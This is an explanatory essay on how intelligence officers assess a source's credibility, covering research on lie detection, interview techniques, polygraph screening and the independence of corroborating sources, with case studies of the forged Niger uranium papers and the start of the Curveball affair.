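Bohumil Svoboda, the refugee engineer, took names from newspapers, so asking him who headed a Prague ministry would have tested only whether he had read them. A question about the building where his supposed informant worked might have been harder for him, provided nobody else in the refugee camp had worked there. Officers who ask every arrival in a camp the same questions should also expect the refugees to discuss them with each other.

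A questioner can give a source the answers without noticing. If an officer asks on Monday who replaced Colonel Novak as commander of the northern depot, the source learns that Novak used to command it and can repeat this to a different officer on Friday. Whoever writes the known-answer questions for the second meeting needs to know what the first officer said.

### When the tested facts differ from the wanted ones

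Good control questions often cover different kinds of facts from those a service pays a source to obtain. *FM 2-22.3 Human Intelligence Collector Operations* recommends using confirmed, stable facts, which favours questions about things like locations, equipment and names. A service most wants to learn about intentions and secret plans, which few people know and which may change overnight.

A supply colonel who falsely claims to have read the air-defence plan could correctly answer many questions about fuel stocks, road distances and the names of regimental commanders. His answers would be good evidence that he is a supply colonel, but not that he has read the plan. To test that claim, the case officer needs a fact from the plan itself, which the service will have only if it has other access to the plan, perhaps through an intercepted message or a second source. If an adversary is directing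 the colonel, asking about that fact may reveal the other access. The service may therefore be reluctant to ask the questions that would test him best.

The officer can also ask something that an honest source in the colonel's position should not know. The manual advises considering beforehand what a person in a given job ought to know, and treating either too much or too little knowledge as a possible sign of deceit. Suppose a real supply colonel would know the code name of an air-defence exercise one time in twenty, and a man coached for the meeting would know it half the time. A correct answer then has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 / 0.5, or ten to one against the colonel. "I don't know" has a ratio of 0.95 / 0.5, or 1.9 in his favour. A real colonel who knows the name might have heard it in the officers' mess, so the officer should ask where he got it before drawing a conclusion.

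A source's motives may also differ between the two kinds of fact. The manual warns about information that serves the person who gives it, as when a member of one ethnic group reports atrocities by a rival group, or a source reports exactly what he needs to collect a promised reward. It adds that such information may still be true and that the questioner must verify it. An exile from a garrison town has no reason to lie about details of the barracks, such as where the gate is or which battalion left in the autumn, but he may have a strong reason to say that the garrison is preparing to invade its neighbour. Ten correct answers about the barracks would be good evidence that he knew the place but hardly any evidence that his claim about the invasion was true.

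## Does a consistent story or a passed polygraph show that a source is truthful?

An officer who cannot independently check a source's claim can still watch the source's manner, look for contradictions, and compare today's account with last month's. *Strong, but Wrong*, a survey of 104 students and 95 police officers, found that both groups expected false statements to contain more contradictions and be less coherent than true ones.

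People who rely on their own impressions to detect lies do little better than chance. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents, covering 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths as they heard them, without training or equipment. They were right 54 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. They correctly identified 61 per cent of the truths but only 47 per cent of the lies.

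An officer with this ability would therefore believe an honest source 61 per cent of the time and a lying one 53 per cent of the time. His belief has a likelihood ratio of 0.61 / 0.53, or about 1.15. If he began with even odds, believing the source should raise his estimate that the source is honest to only about 54 per cent. Experience doesn't seem to help much. Science News' *Lie defectives* reported that when the same two psychologists later analysed individual scores, nearly everyone scored close to the average, and experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones.

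The 54 per cent figure also depends on the fact that experimenters usually use equal numbers of lies and truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's results with this in mind. Judges with the same habits would be right about 60 per cent of the time if nine statements in ten were true, but about 48 per cent of the time if nine in ten were lies, even though their ability to tell the two apart had not changed.

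In *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011), Hartwig and Bond tested whether such poor results occur because people look for the wrong signs. Their analysis suggests a more basic problem, which is that even the best behavioural signs are only weakly connected with lying. They suggest asking questions that make liars and truthful people behave differently, and *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* endorses this remedy.

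### Four kinds of consistency

Suppose the clerk in the transport ministry says that his cousin, the driver, told him about the tankers at a wedding. An officer could find an inconsistency in four places:

- Within one account: an hour later, the clerk says that his cousin told him over the telephone.
- Between repeated accounts: he says "at a wedding" in March and "over the telephone" in June.
- Between people questioned separately: the clerk remembers a wedding and the driver remembers a telephone call.
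- Between account and evidence: border records show that the driver was abroad on the day of the wedding.

Swedish psychologists Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall proposed a "repeat versus reconstruct" hypothesis, under which a liar's account should be at least as consistent from one telling to the next as a truthful person's. A liar knows that contradictions look bad, so he memorises one version and repeats it. A truthful person usually reconstructs the event from memory each time, and a different question or mood may bring back different parts of it. He leaves out some details, adds others and makes mistakes.

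An early Dutch experiment by Wagenaar and Dalderop fits the hypothesis. Six pairs of people visited a zoo and six other pairs invented a visit. When the experimenters questioned everyone individually, the lying pairs agreed with each other more than the truthful pairs did. The study was very small and was never published, but Granhag, Strömwall and a colleague later found a similar result. They compared pairs who had eaten lunch together with pairs who had agreed to claim that they had, and the liars' stories overlapped more. In two rounds of interviews, the whole group produced only three outright contradictions, and the truthful people added more new information in the second round.

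New information isn't a dependable sign of honesty either. Granhag and Strömwall had earlier shown people a staged violent incident and interviewed them three times over eleven days, asking half of them to lie to protect the attackers. In that study, the liars added more new information than the truthful witnesses. The truthful witnesses could prepare at length, so they may have been repeating a script too.

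An officer who distrusts every change in a story may discard good reporting. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* cites an experiment in which Gilbert and Fisher compared what people recalled about an event on two occasions. Details that appeared both times were 95 per cent accurate, those dropped the second time were 93 per cent accurate, and those added the second time were 87 per cent accurate. Contradictory details were rare and only 49 per cent accurate, as expected, since two contradictory statements can't both be right. So when the clerk remembers in June that the tankers had military escorts, the officer should ask why he didn't mention it in March, but the delay is weak evidence that the detail is false. CIA officers faced a much harder version of this problem with Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1964 and often contradicted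 himself.

By 2013 psychologists had enough experiments to estimate likelihood ratios for consistency. In the studies that counted individual details, the ratio in favour of honesty ranged from 0.5 to 2.0. At 0.5, a consistent detail was twice as likely to come from a liar as from an honest person. Inconsistency was stronger evidence of lying in a few studies, with ratios between 4.0 and 8.4. But these studies used an artificial, automated interview or gave people a mentally taxing task. For comparison, a properly conducted eyewitness identification has a ratio of about 15.

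*What does consistency reveal about credibility?* has since pooled 52 studies with about 4,370 participants. It measures each difference by *g*, the gap between the average truthful person and the average liar divided by the spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, *g* also determines the chance that a random truthful person would be more consistent than a random liar, which is 50 per cent when consistency is useless as a sign of truthfulness.

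| Kind of consistency | *g* | Chance that the truthful person is more consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Within one account | 0.22 | 56% |
| Between repeated accounts | 0.05 | 51% |
| Between people questioned separately | 0.39 | 61% |
| Between account and evidence | 1.38 | 84% |

Within a single account, the small difference between liars and truthful people came mainly from a few outright contradictions, and the analysts call it fragile. For repeated accounts, the results would be nearly ten times as likely if the two groups were equally consistent as if they were not. The figure for people questioned separately is so uncertain that there may be no real difference.

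Only the comparison with evidence separated liars from truthful people well, and the service often lacks evidence. An officer can always compare this month's account with last month's, but he seems to learn the least from that comparison.

### Questions a liar did not expect

Memorised stories have gaps that an interviewer can ask about. In *Outsmarting the Liars*, Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009) studied pairs who had eaten together in a restaurant and pairs who only claimed to have done so. The interviewers questioned each person alone, starting with questions a liar would expect, such as what the pair had done in the restaurant. They then asked who had finished eating first and where the pair had sat in relation to the front door, and had each person draw the layout.

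Lying partners agreed with each other as well as truthful ones did on the expected questions, but contradicted each other more on the unexpected ones. Using the answers to the unexpected questions, especially the drawings, the researchers could classify up to 80 per cent of people correctly. If the errors fell equally on liars and truthful people, the likelihood ratio would be 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. The 80 per cent figure is the best result from several comparisons, and later experiments with unexpected questions found only small to medium differences.

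A case officer can seldom interview a second person separately to check a source's story, so he needs unexpected questions that work on one person. In some experiments, interviewers asked for the same information in two forms. Leins and colleagues had participants either carry out tasks in a room or pretend they had, then interviewed them twice about what was in it. Truthful people were more consistent than liars, and the difference was larger when participants described the room in one interview and drew it in the other. Someone who has seen a room can describe or draw it from memory, but a liar may have prepared only a verbal description.

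In another experiment, closer to espionage, Vrij and colleagues sent participants on a mission during which two interviewers stopped them, one from a friendly organisation and one from a hostile one. Each interviewer asked them to describe their route in the order travelled and then in reverse. Participants told the friendly interviewer the truth and lied to the hostile one, and they contradicted themselves considerably more often when lying.

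*The Unexpected Questions Technique*, an interviewing guide from CREST, a British research centre on security threats, mentions a study in which liars gave more detail than truthful people about outcomes but less about the process. An officer could apply this by asking the clerk how he and his cousin came to discuss fuel, as well as what his cousin told him.

These questions stop working once a liar expects them. For Deeb's doctoral thesis, *(In)Consistencies as Cues to Deception*, 144 people visited a restaurant for either ten minutes or thirty seconds and later used the visit as an alibi. Liars who knew beforehand that they would have to draw the restaurant included more details than truthful participants. Liars who didn't know were as consistent as truthful participants, so surprise didn't always expose a liar. If an officer asks every source for a sketch, a controlled source can tell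 the service directing him, which can then warn the next agent it sends.

### Letting the source commit himself first

A service that does have evidence can waste it by showing it too early. Maria Hartwig, Granhag and their colleagues developed a method called the strategic use of evidence. Its basic form has three steps:

1. Before the interview, the interviewer works out what innocent explanations the evidence might have.
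2. He asks about the events, including those innocent explanations, without revealing what he knows.
3. Only then does he disclose the evidence and ask about any contradiction.

In one of their experiments, guilty participants stole a wallet from a briefcase in a video shop. Innocent participants moved the same briefcase while looking for a film, so both groups left fingerprints on it. A thief who doesn't know about the fingerprints has a reason to deny touching the briefcase, while an innocent customer has no reason to hide having moved it. If the interviewer reveals the fingerprints first, the thief can also say that he moved the briefcase to look for a film, and the two accounts become hard to tell apart.

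In 2006 the same group reported a test with 82 police trainees. Half received training in the method, and each trainee then interviewed someone suspected of a mock theft. The trained interviewers judged correctly 85 per cent of the time and the untrained ones 56 per cent. If their errors fell equally on guilty and innocent suspects, a trained interviewer's judgement would have a likelihood ratio of about 5.7 and an untrained one's about 1.3. Both groups had the same kind of evidence, so the improvement came from how the trained interviewers used it.

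A later version discloses the evidence gradually. The interviewer might begin by saying he has information that the suspect was in the neighbourhood, and end by showing video footage of the suspect entering the house. This should lead a liar to keep changing his story to fit the evidence. In an experiment about a stolen book, gradual disclosure produced the largest difference between innocent and guilty suspects in how well their accounts fitted the evidence. But the guilty suspects' accounts fitted it nearly as well as when the interviewer showed it at the start. The difference arose because the innocent suspects' accounts were unusually consistent with the evidence, which isn't what the theory predicted.

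For the clerk, the evidence might be a photograph of him leaving a security ministry office on a Thursday evening. The case officer should first ask what he did that week, whether his work ever takes him to other ministries, and whether he knows anyone in the security service. If the clerk mentions the office and says he delivers transport permits there, the photograph is no longer suspicious. If he says he was at home, the officer has found an important contradiction and need not show him the photograph. Showing it would reveal to a controlled source that the officer's service is watching him, and he would pass that on.

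### Students and trained agents

Most participants in these experiments were university students. Psychologists asked them to lie about lunches and small thefts, and they lost little or nothing if they failed. A suspect or a source who lies is breaking a rule and may face prison, so the results may not apply to them.

A 2014 meta-analysis by Hartwig and Bond found no significant difference in how detectable lies were between students and other liars, stronger and weaker motives, or emotional and unemotional lies. Rehearsal has not always helped liars much either. In an automated interview about people's lives and recent activities, Walczyk and colleagues found that the odds of a consistent answer were ten times higher for truthful people than for unrehearsed liars, and eight times higher than for rehearsed liars.

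But rehearsing for a laboratory interview is very different from preparing for months with a professional service. Someone can play the case officer and ask the agent every question that earlier agents have faced. The service can rent the flat he will claim as his home and have him live there. If his story includes lunch in a restaurant, the service can send him to eat there with the right person, and when the case officer asks him to draw the restaurant, he will draw it from memory.

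A fabricator working alone is more like the student. He has to invent events and remember what he invented, and an unexpected question about how his informant heard the news may force him to improvise. He still has more time than a student and can keep notes between meetings. A controlled source with a real job and real access may have to lie about little except whom he serves. Granhag, Mac Giolla and colleagues came closer to the controlled source's situation in *Discriminating Between Statements of True and False Intent*, where people used cover stories to hide criminal plans in mock security settings, but these liars were not professionals either. Unexpected questions are therefore a reasonable test for fabrication but probably a poor one for hostile control, at least when the controlling service prepares its agents carefully.

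### What a polygraph measures

A polygraph records breathing, sweating, blood pressure and heart rate while a person answers questions. It doesn't measure lying, so the examiner infers from these reactions whether the person was truthful.

*A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021) describes the most widely used version of the polygraph test. The examiner asks relevant questions, such as "Have you told anyone in the security ministry about our meetings?", and comparison questions so broad that almost anyone would lie or feel unsure, such as "Have you ever deceived someone who trusted you?" The examiner expects a source who lies about the meetings to react more strongly to the relevant question, and one who tells the truth about them to react more strongly to the comparison question.

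This reasoning can fail because an honest source may also be terrified by the question about the security ministry. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the scientific evidence, found that fear of being judged deceptive and anxiety about the test can produce the same reactions as deception. It also cited evidence that truthful people may react like liars when others believe they are guilty.

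The US Congress ordered polygraph tests for 13,000 Department of Energy employees in 1999 and extended them to about 20,000 the following year. According to the Congressional Research Service (2003), continuing opposition from staff at the department's nuclear laboratories was part of the reason Congress asked for the scientific review in 2001.

The National Research Council used 57 studies to estimate the polygraph's accuracy. All concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes, and the people tested had no training in beating the test. Under those conditions the polygraph distinguished lies from truths "well above chance, though well below perfection". The reviewers thought these studies overstated its accuracy in practice. They expected it to be less accurate in screening, where the examiner doesn't know what the person may have done and has to ask vague questions, such as whether he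 has ever revealed classified information.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

When a test looks for something rare, most of its alarms are false, even if the test is fairly accurate. The National Research Council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen spy would have a more suspicious result than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90 per cent of the time. The council considered this better than real screening was likely to achieve. Examiners could set the threshold for failing the test low, to catch most of the spies, or high, to spare loyal employees.

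| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

At the threshold that catches eight of the ten spies, a spy fails 80 per cent of the time and a loyal employee 16 per cent. The likelihood ratio for a failure is 0.80 / 0.16, or 5, which is respectable evidence. But only 10 of the 10,000 employees are spies, so the prior odds that an employee is a spy are 1 to 999. A failure raises them to 5 to 999, which is about a 0.5 per cent chance. Investigators would have to examine 1,606 people to find the eight spies.

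With the higher threshold, 41 employees fail, but eight of the ten spies pass. An employee's chance of being a spy is 1 in 1,000 before the test and about 1 in 1,245 after he passes, so his employer learns very little from the result. The reviewers were worried to find that counterintelligence officials widely believed that passing the polygraph clears a person.

Failing a polygraph is much stronger evidence of guilt in a criminal investigation. If 5,000 of the 10,000 people were guilty suspects, between 83 and 98 per cent of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the threshold. A detective's good experience with the polygraph is therefore weak evidence that it would work well for screening thousands of employees.

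### Deterrence and admissions

Defenders of screening reply that it does more than catch spies through their physical reactions. An employee who expects a test may decide not to sell secrets, and one who takes it may confess. The National Research Council accepted that both effects were likely. Examiners had many stories of admissions, but there was no direct scientific evidence of how useful the tests were in this way. A test would not need a strict threshold to deter employees, as long as they believed they might fail.

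This defence could hold even if the polygraph couldn't detect lies. In a technique called the bogus pipeline, an interrogator uses an inert device that the person believes is a polygraph. The National Research Council found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with the fake one. A confession can be valuable however the examiner obtained it, because investigators can check what the person admits. But the defence doesn't make a pass evidence of truthfulness. If an employee was not deterred and does not confess, the examiner has only the chart, which has the weaknesses already described.

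Polygraph testing may also do serious harm to loyal staff. The CIA at one point had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and the officers involved were effectively suspended, some for years. The FBI, by contrast, tested about 700 employees after discovering that its agent Robert Hanssen had been spying for Moscow, and its director said that fewer than 1 per cent had unresolved results. The National Research Council thought that a programme that failed so few people would probably have passed Hanssen too, even if he had taken the test three times in fifteen years without trying to beat it.

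### The dispute since 2003

In *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019) reviewed fifteen years of newer research and concluded that its quality had changed little and that the National Research Council's conclusions still stood. They judged that the technique does better than chance but that its error rate is unknown.

Honts and colleagues disagreed. They combined 138 sets of results and found a correlation of 0.69 between people's truthfulness and their polygraph results, where 1 would be perfect and 0 worthless. The test was more accurate when the people tested were more motivated, which counts against the objection that laboratory results must exaggerate how well it works when more is at stake. They deliberately included weak studies to cover as many conditions as possible, and acknowledged limitations in the field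 research. Handler, a co-author, worked for Converus, which sells lie-detection technology, so he had a commercial interest in the subject.

Mass screening would work poorly even if the polygraph were 90 per cent accurate, as some defenders claim. In a workforce of 10,000 that included ten spies, the test might catch nine of them and wrongly fail 10 per cent of the loyal employees, or 999 people. Fewer than one in a hundred of those who failed would then be a spy.

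The polygraph's error rate is hard to establish outside the laboratory because nobody knows for certain who lied, and two examiners who agree about a chart may both be wrong. Banks also screen applicants and staff with polygraphs, as *Building a second-opinion tool for classical polygraph* describes. In a recent dispute over such screening, Asonov and colleagues argued that an unbiased professional who reviews a test can detect the first examiner's errors. Their critics replied in *The unassailable nature of ground truth in scientific research* that such a review shows only that the reviewer disagrees with the first examiner.

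Another kind of polygraph test looks for concealed knowledge. The examiner mentions several possible details of a crime and watches for a stronger reaction to the true one, which an innocent person shouldn't recognise. In *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, a recent mock-crime experiment, the test correctly classified 15 of 17 guilty people and 15 of 17 innocent ones, a likelihood ratio of 7.5. The examiner had already excluded five other people because he saw signs that some participants were trying to distort their results, for example by breathing deeply or moving their fingers.

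The National Research Council suggested that interrogators could use concealed-knowledge tests to look for members of al-Qaeda among prisoners, by asking about the layout of training camps that few outsiders had seen. An intelligence service could likewise test whether a source recognises the villa where its opponent trains agents, if the service knows about the villa and the source has no innocent reason to know about it. Those conditions are uncommon. Japan is the only country where police use these tests widely, and Honts and colleagues estimate that even there examiners use them in about 0.6 per cent of criminal investigations.

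### Testing a source instead of an employee

False sources are probably much more common among people selling secrets than spies are among laboratory staff, so false alarms are less of a problem. Suppose one source in five is false, and the polygraph is as accurate as it was at the threshold that caught eight spies out of ten. A source who fails then has a 56 per cent chance of being false, and one who passes has about a 6 per cent chance. On those figures, the test would be well worth giving.

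They assume, however, that the false source has not learned to beat the polygraph. People can deliberately alter every reaction that a polygraph records, and the National Research Council was most concerned about those with a strong incentive and the resources to do so. An intelligence service can buy a polygraph, hire an examiner and let its agent practise. The reviewers asked federal agencies for classified research on such countermeasures but obtained none.

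If practice makes a controlled source no more likely to fail a polygraph than an honest one, passing has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the chance that the source is false stays at 20 per cent. An officer who relies on results from untrained people will put it at 6 per cent. The CIA was similarly overconfident about several Cuban agents who passed its polygraph tests while working for Havana.

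## When does a second source count as confirmation?

When a service has no photograph or border record to compare with a report, it often looks for another person who agrees with it. That person's agreement is evidence only to the extent that he could have said something different if the report were false. Suppose the clerk in the transport ministry reports tankers going to a missile base, and a colleague who heard the story from him reports them too. The colleague would have said this whether or not there were any tankers, so his report adds no evidence.

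Suppose two sources each affirm a claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. Each affirmation then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The sources are independent if, given whether the claim is true, what one says does not change the probability of what the other says. In that case the ratios multiply, so two affirmations together have a likelihood ratio of 4 × 4 = 16.

Now suppose the second source repeats the first three times in four and otherwise reports what he has found out for himself. After the first has affirmed the claim, the probability that the second will agree is

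- if the claim is true: 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.95
- if the claim is false: 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.80

His agreement has a ratio of only 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19, and the two reports together have a ratio of 4.75. The table shows the results for other amounts of repetition, assuming the officer first thought the claim 20 per cent likely. One report alone would raise that to 50 per cent.

| How often the second source repeats the first | Ratio for both reports | Probability of the claim |
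|---|---|---|
| Never | 16 | 80% |
| One time in four | 8.5 | 68% |
| Half the time | 6 | 60% |
| Three times in four | 4.75 | 54% |
| Always | 4 | 50% |

About eight people who each repeat the first source three times in four would together add as much confirmation as one independent source. But if one of them contradicts the first source, he must be reporting his own information, so his denial counts as much as an independent source's would.

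### Followers and unreliable witnesses

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked whether a layperson should believe whichever side has more experts. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Their number is no evidence that he is right, because they would agree with him just as readily if he were wrong. A follower's agreement adds something if the follower is more likely to agree when the guru is right, perhaps because he checks some of what he hears, so Goldman did not require complete independence. By the same reasoning, an intelligence service that passes on a report adds some evidence if it investigated the report first, but none if it merely retyped it. Agreement among AI models that tend to make the same mistakes raises the same problem.

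In *Bayesian Epistemology*, Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003) worked out how much agreement between witnesses should raise confidence in a claim when nobody knows whether the witnesses are reliable. In their basic model, a reliable witness tells the truth and an unreliable one answers at random. Suppose an officer thinks each of two sources is as likely to be reliable as not. He asks whether the tankers travel by rail, which he considers 50 per cent likely, and an unreliable source would say yes half the time. If both say yes, the probability rises to 90 per cent. He then asks which of a hundred equally likely sidings the tankers use. If both name siding 17, its probability rises from 1 per cent to 99 per cent. The more surprising claim ends up more probable because two people guessing separately would hardly ever pick the same wrong siding.

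Two sources could easily report the same odd detail about a railway siding if the same railwayman had told them both. Their close agreement suggests that something connects the two reports, but the officer still has to find out whether the sources learned about the siding independently or both heard about it from the railwayman.

The model would also mislead an officer who applied it to fabricators, because it can give more weight to one witness repeating a claim than to two independent witnesses agreeing on it. Suppose a witness has a one-in-five chance of being reliable, and an unreliable witness affirms a claim one time in five. Two affirmations from the same witness then have a likelihood ratio of 7.25, while one each from two independent witnesses have a ratio of about 5.1. The repetition counts for more because a witness who answered at random would probably have contradicted himself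 the second time. But a fabricator can memorise his answer, so his repetition adds no support, though it may still impress readers. The WMD Commission found that a run of items on one topic in the president's daily intelligence briefing gave an impression of confirmation even when they all came from a single source.

### How sources lose their independence

Sources can come to agree in at least six ways that have little or nothing to do with whether the claim is true.

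| Why the sources agree | What the officer can do |
|---|---|
| They heard it from the same sub-source | Ask each who told him, when and where, and compare the answers |
| One fabricator sells to several services | Compare identifying details and original texts with the other services |
| Liaison services, meaning friendly foreign services, pass on each other's reports | Ask each whether it collected the information itself, and count them as one until they answer |
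| A press story reached all of them | Search for earlier published versions and ask about details they omitted |
| Questioners revealed what they hoped to hear | Keep the wording of every question, and send someone to the second source who doesn't know what the first one said |
| One adversary directs several agents | Look for evidence that the adversary could not have arranged |

Most of these remedies involve tracing a claim back to the original witness or document. The early Cold War paper mills profited because their customers rarely managed to do this, and analysts faced the same problem with the sources who seemed to support Curveball. A liaison partner may refuse to name its source to protect him, but it could still say whether its ally is relying on the same man.

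Tracing is of little use when an adversary directs several agents. Each may be a real official with his own job and his own plausible way of learning the news, and the trail from each will lead to a different place. Suppose four agents affirm a claim, each with the usual ratio of 4. If they are independent, the combined ratio is 256. But suppose there is one chance in ten that a single hostile service directs all four and would have them affirm the claim whether or not it was true. The probability that all four agree is then

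- if the claim is true: 0.9 × 0.8⁴ + 0.1 ≈ 0.47
- if the claim is false: 0.9 × 0.2⁴ + 0.1 ≈ 0.10

and the ratio falls from 256 to about 4.6. More agents would not help. With ten unanimous agents the ratio is only about 2, because ten honest but fallible people would all affirm a true claim only about 11 per cent of the time. An officer who has never heard any of his agents contradict another should wonder why.

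### The Niger papers

In 2001 and 2002, reports that Iraq was trying to buy uranium from Niger reached Washington by several routes. *Niger Uranium Rumors Wouldn’t Die*, in the Los Angeles Times, traced these seemingly separate reports to one set of forged papers. An American intelligence official told the newspaper that people had not recognised "the same bad information coming in different doors". This is circular reporting, in which one claim arrives by several routes and is mistaken for several confirmations.

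Rocco Martino, a former Italian spy who sold information to governments and journalists, was offering the papers for sale. He said he had got them from a woman at Niger's embassy in Rome who worked with Italian intelligence, and that he had believed they were genuine. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Italians Debate Role in Operative’s Saga*, Italy's government repeatedly denied that its military intelligence service had fabricated them. The FBI investigated for two years and concluded that the forgery was a moneymaking scheme, but the Los Angeles Times (2005) reported that the FBI then reopened the case.

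On 15 October 2001 the CIA circulated a report from a foreign service that Niger had agreed to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq. A second report, on 5 February 2002, included what the service called the "verbatim text" of the agreement. Both came from the same service, widely reported to be Italian, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*. The American Prospect describes the second as almost an exact transcription of information in the forged papers, which the CIA did not yet have. A week later the Defense Intelligence Agency issued its own report, with a title announcing a sale of 500 tons a year, but did not assess whether the information was credible.

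Some analysts were impressed because the text matched earlier intelligence that Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican had arranged to visit Niger in February 1999. The visit was real, but a forger who knew about it could have built his story around it, so the match was weak evidence for the sale.

Vice President Dick Cheney asked for more information, and in late February 2002 the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, the former ambassador. Its report on his trip described him only as a contact with excellent access. Wilson concluded that a sale was highly unlikely. A former prime minister of Niger told him that he knew of no contract, but that an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations" in 1999, which the former prime minister took to mean uranium. According to the US Senate Intelligence Committee's *Niger Conclusions*, most analysts thought Wilson's report made the original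 reports more credible, while the State Department's analysts thought it supported their doubts. The former prime minister's remark was some evidence that Iraq had been interested in uranium, but it did not confirm a signed agreement.

In March the CIA issued a third report from the same foreign service and noted that the agreement gave the wrong day of the week for its date. According to the WMD Commission, the papers mentioned "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday.

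French intelligence had a better chance of finding the origin. Martino had offered it the papers for $100,000 early in 2002. That summer the CIA asked the French about a purchase of 500 tons. Alain Chouet headed the French service's work on weapons proliferation, and his staff recognised details from Martino's file. They examined the papers, judged them forgeries and returned them without paying his price. Chouet also sent a team to Niger, and it found no evidence of a sale.

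According to a passage of the Senate committee's report quoted by Talking Points Memo, the American government learned on 4 March 2003 that the French had used the same papers as the basis for their initial assessment that Iraq had sought uranium. This is hard to reconcile with Chouet's account. His staff may have rejected the papers while another part of the French government kept relying on them, or his recollection may be too favourable. Either way, French support for the claim was not independent of the Italian reports.

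The papers themselves reached the Americans in October 2002 through a journalist. Martino offered them to Elisabetta Burba of the Italian magazine *Panorama* for about $18,000, and her editor sent her to the US embassy in Rome to ask whether they were authentic. A State Department analyst noticed an odd stamp. He also found a companion paper that, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Yellowcake to 'Plamegate'*, outlined a joint military campaign by Iraq and Iran, run from Niger's embassy in Rome. He warned other agencies, but CIA headquarters took several months to obtain copies and then did not examine them carefully.

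In November a West African businessman called a US Navy investigator in Marseilles and said that barrels of uranium bound for Iraq were in a warehouse in Benin. An American defence attaché went there in December and saw what appeared to be bales of cotton. The Defense Intelligence Agency was still citing the Navy's original report the following June.

On 28 January 2003 President Bush told Congress that the British government had learned that Iraq had recently sought uranium from Africa. Paul Pillar, a former senior CIA analyst, later said that the White House credited the British because the CIA would not vouch for the claim. Senior CIA officials had told Congress they thought the British were exaggerating, but a listener might reasonably have assumed that American and British intelligence agreed.

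### A search on Google

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, had been asking the British and American governments for evidence for months. The Americans gave it copies of Burba's papers in February 2003. Several days later Jacques Baute, who led its nuclear inspections in Iraq, used Google to check a letter supposedly written by Niger's president in 2000. The letter referred to the constitution of 1965, but Baute found a newspaper article showing that Niger had changed its constitution in 1999. He had been looking for ways the papers could help him catch the Iraqis, but now he began to question whether they were real.

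His team compared the form, contents and signatures of the papers with genuine correspondence from Niger's government. They found faulty letterheads, forged signatures and wrong titles for officials. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's head, told the Security Council that the papers were "not authentic", a finding set out in the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. Four days later the CIA wrote in *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) that it did not dispute this. In early April, after the invasion had begun, the CIA recalled all three of its original reports.

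ElBaradei's conclusion covered only the alleged sale. The IAEA pointed out in its *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) that the forgery did not prove that Iraq had never sought uranium.

### What the British claim rested on

The British government had published its claim in September 2002 and did not withdraw it, saying that its judgement rested on other evidence. In July 2003 the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Decision to go to War in Iraq* called it "very odd indeed" that the government was still reviewing that evidence eight months later.

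A year later, the *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), an official inquiry under Lord Butler, supported the government. According to excerpts in Fox News' *Raw Data*, the inquiry found that Britain had intelligence from several sources that the purpose of the Iraqi visit in 1999 was to acquire uranium. It called this intelligence credible because uranium made up almost three-quarters of Niger's exports. It also noted that Britain had claimed only that Iraq sought uranium, not that it bought any. The inquiry reasoned that the forged papers did not undermine the British assessment because Britain did not have them when it made that assessment.

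This last argument is incomplete. The CIA did not have the papers either when it issued its first three reports, yet all three reports depended on them. To show that the British sources were independent, someone would have to trace each source's claims to their origin. Butler's committee may have seen enough to do this, but its published conclusions give only the number and variety of the sources. Martino claimed that Italy's intelligence service had sent the file to the British, but Italian authorities denied this.

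The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for banned weapons after the invasion, found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. *The search for WMD*, from Britain's later Iraq Inquiry, notes that the group found one offer of uranium to Baghdad, which the Iraqis had turned down because of sanctions. The British told the IAEA that they could not share their intelligence because it came from another government. According to American officials, they also refused to give it to the CIA. Without that intelligence, neither agency could tell whether the British had found a second source or had received Martino's information by another route.

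## Why was Curveball believed?

The reports of uranium from Niger seemed to come from several sources, but for Iraq's biological weapons, American intelligence relied almost entirely on one asylum seeker in Germany, code-named Curveball. He said that Iraq was making germ weapons in factories mounted on trailers. In October 2002, largely on his word, the American agencies declared with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. The factories did not exist, and the CIA did not question him until seventeen months after that declaration.

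### From Munich to the Security Council

CBS News identified Curveball as Rafid Ahmed Alwan, according to *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007), a commentary on the declassified documents. He arrived in Munich from North Africa in November 1999, said he was a chemical engineer and asked for political asylum. When officers of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, questioned him, he said that Iraq had moved its germ-weapons work onto trailers in 1995 to hide it from UN inspectors, and that one of the mobile plants had begun production as early as 1997. He also claimed to have been present in 1998 when an accident during a production run killed twelve workers.

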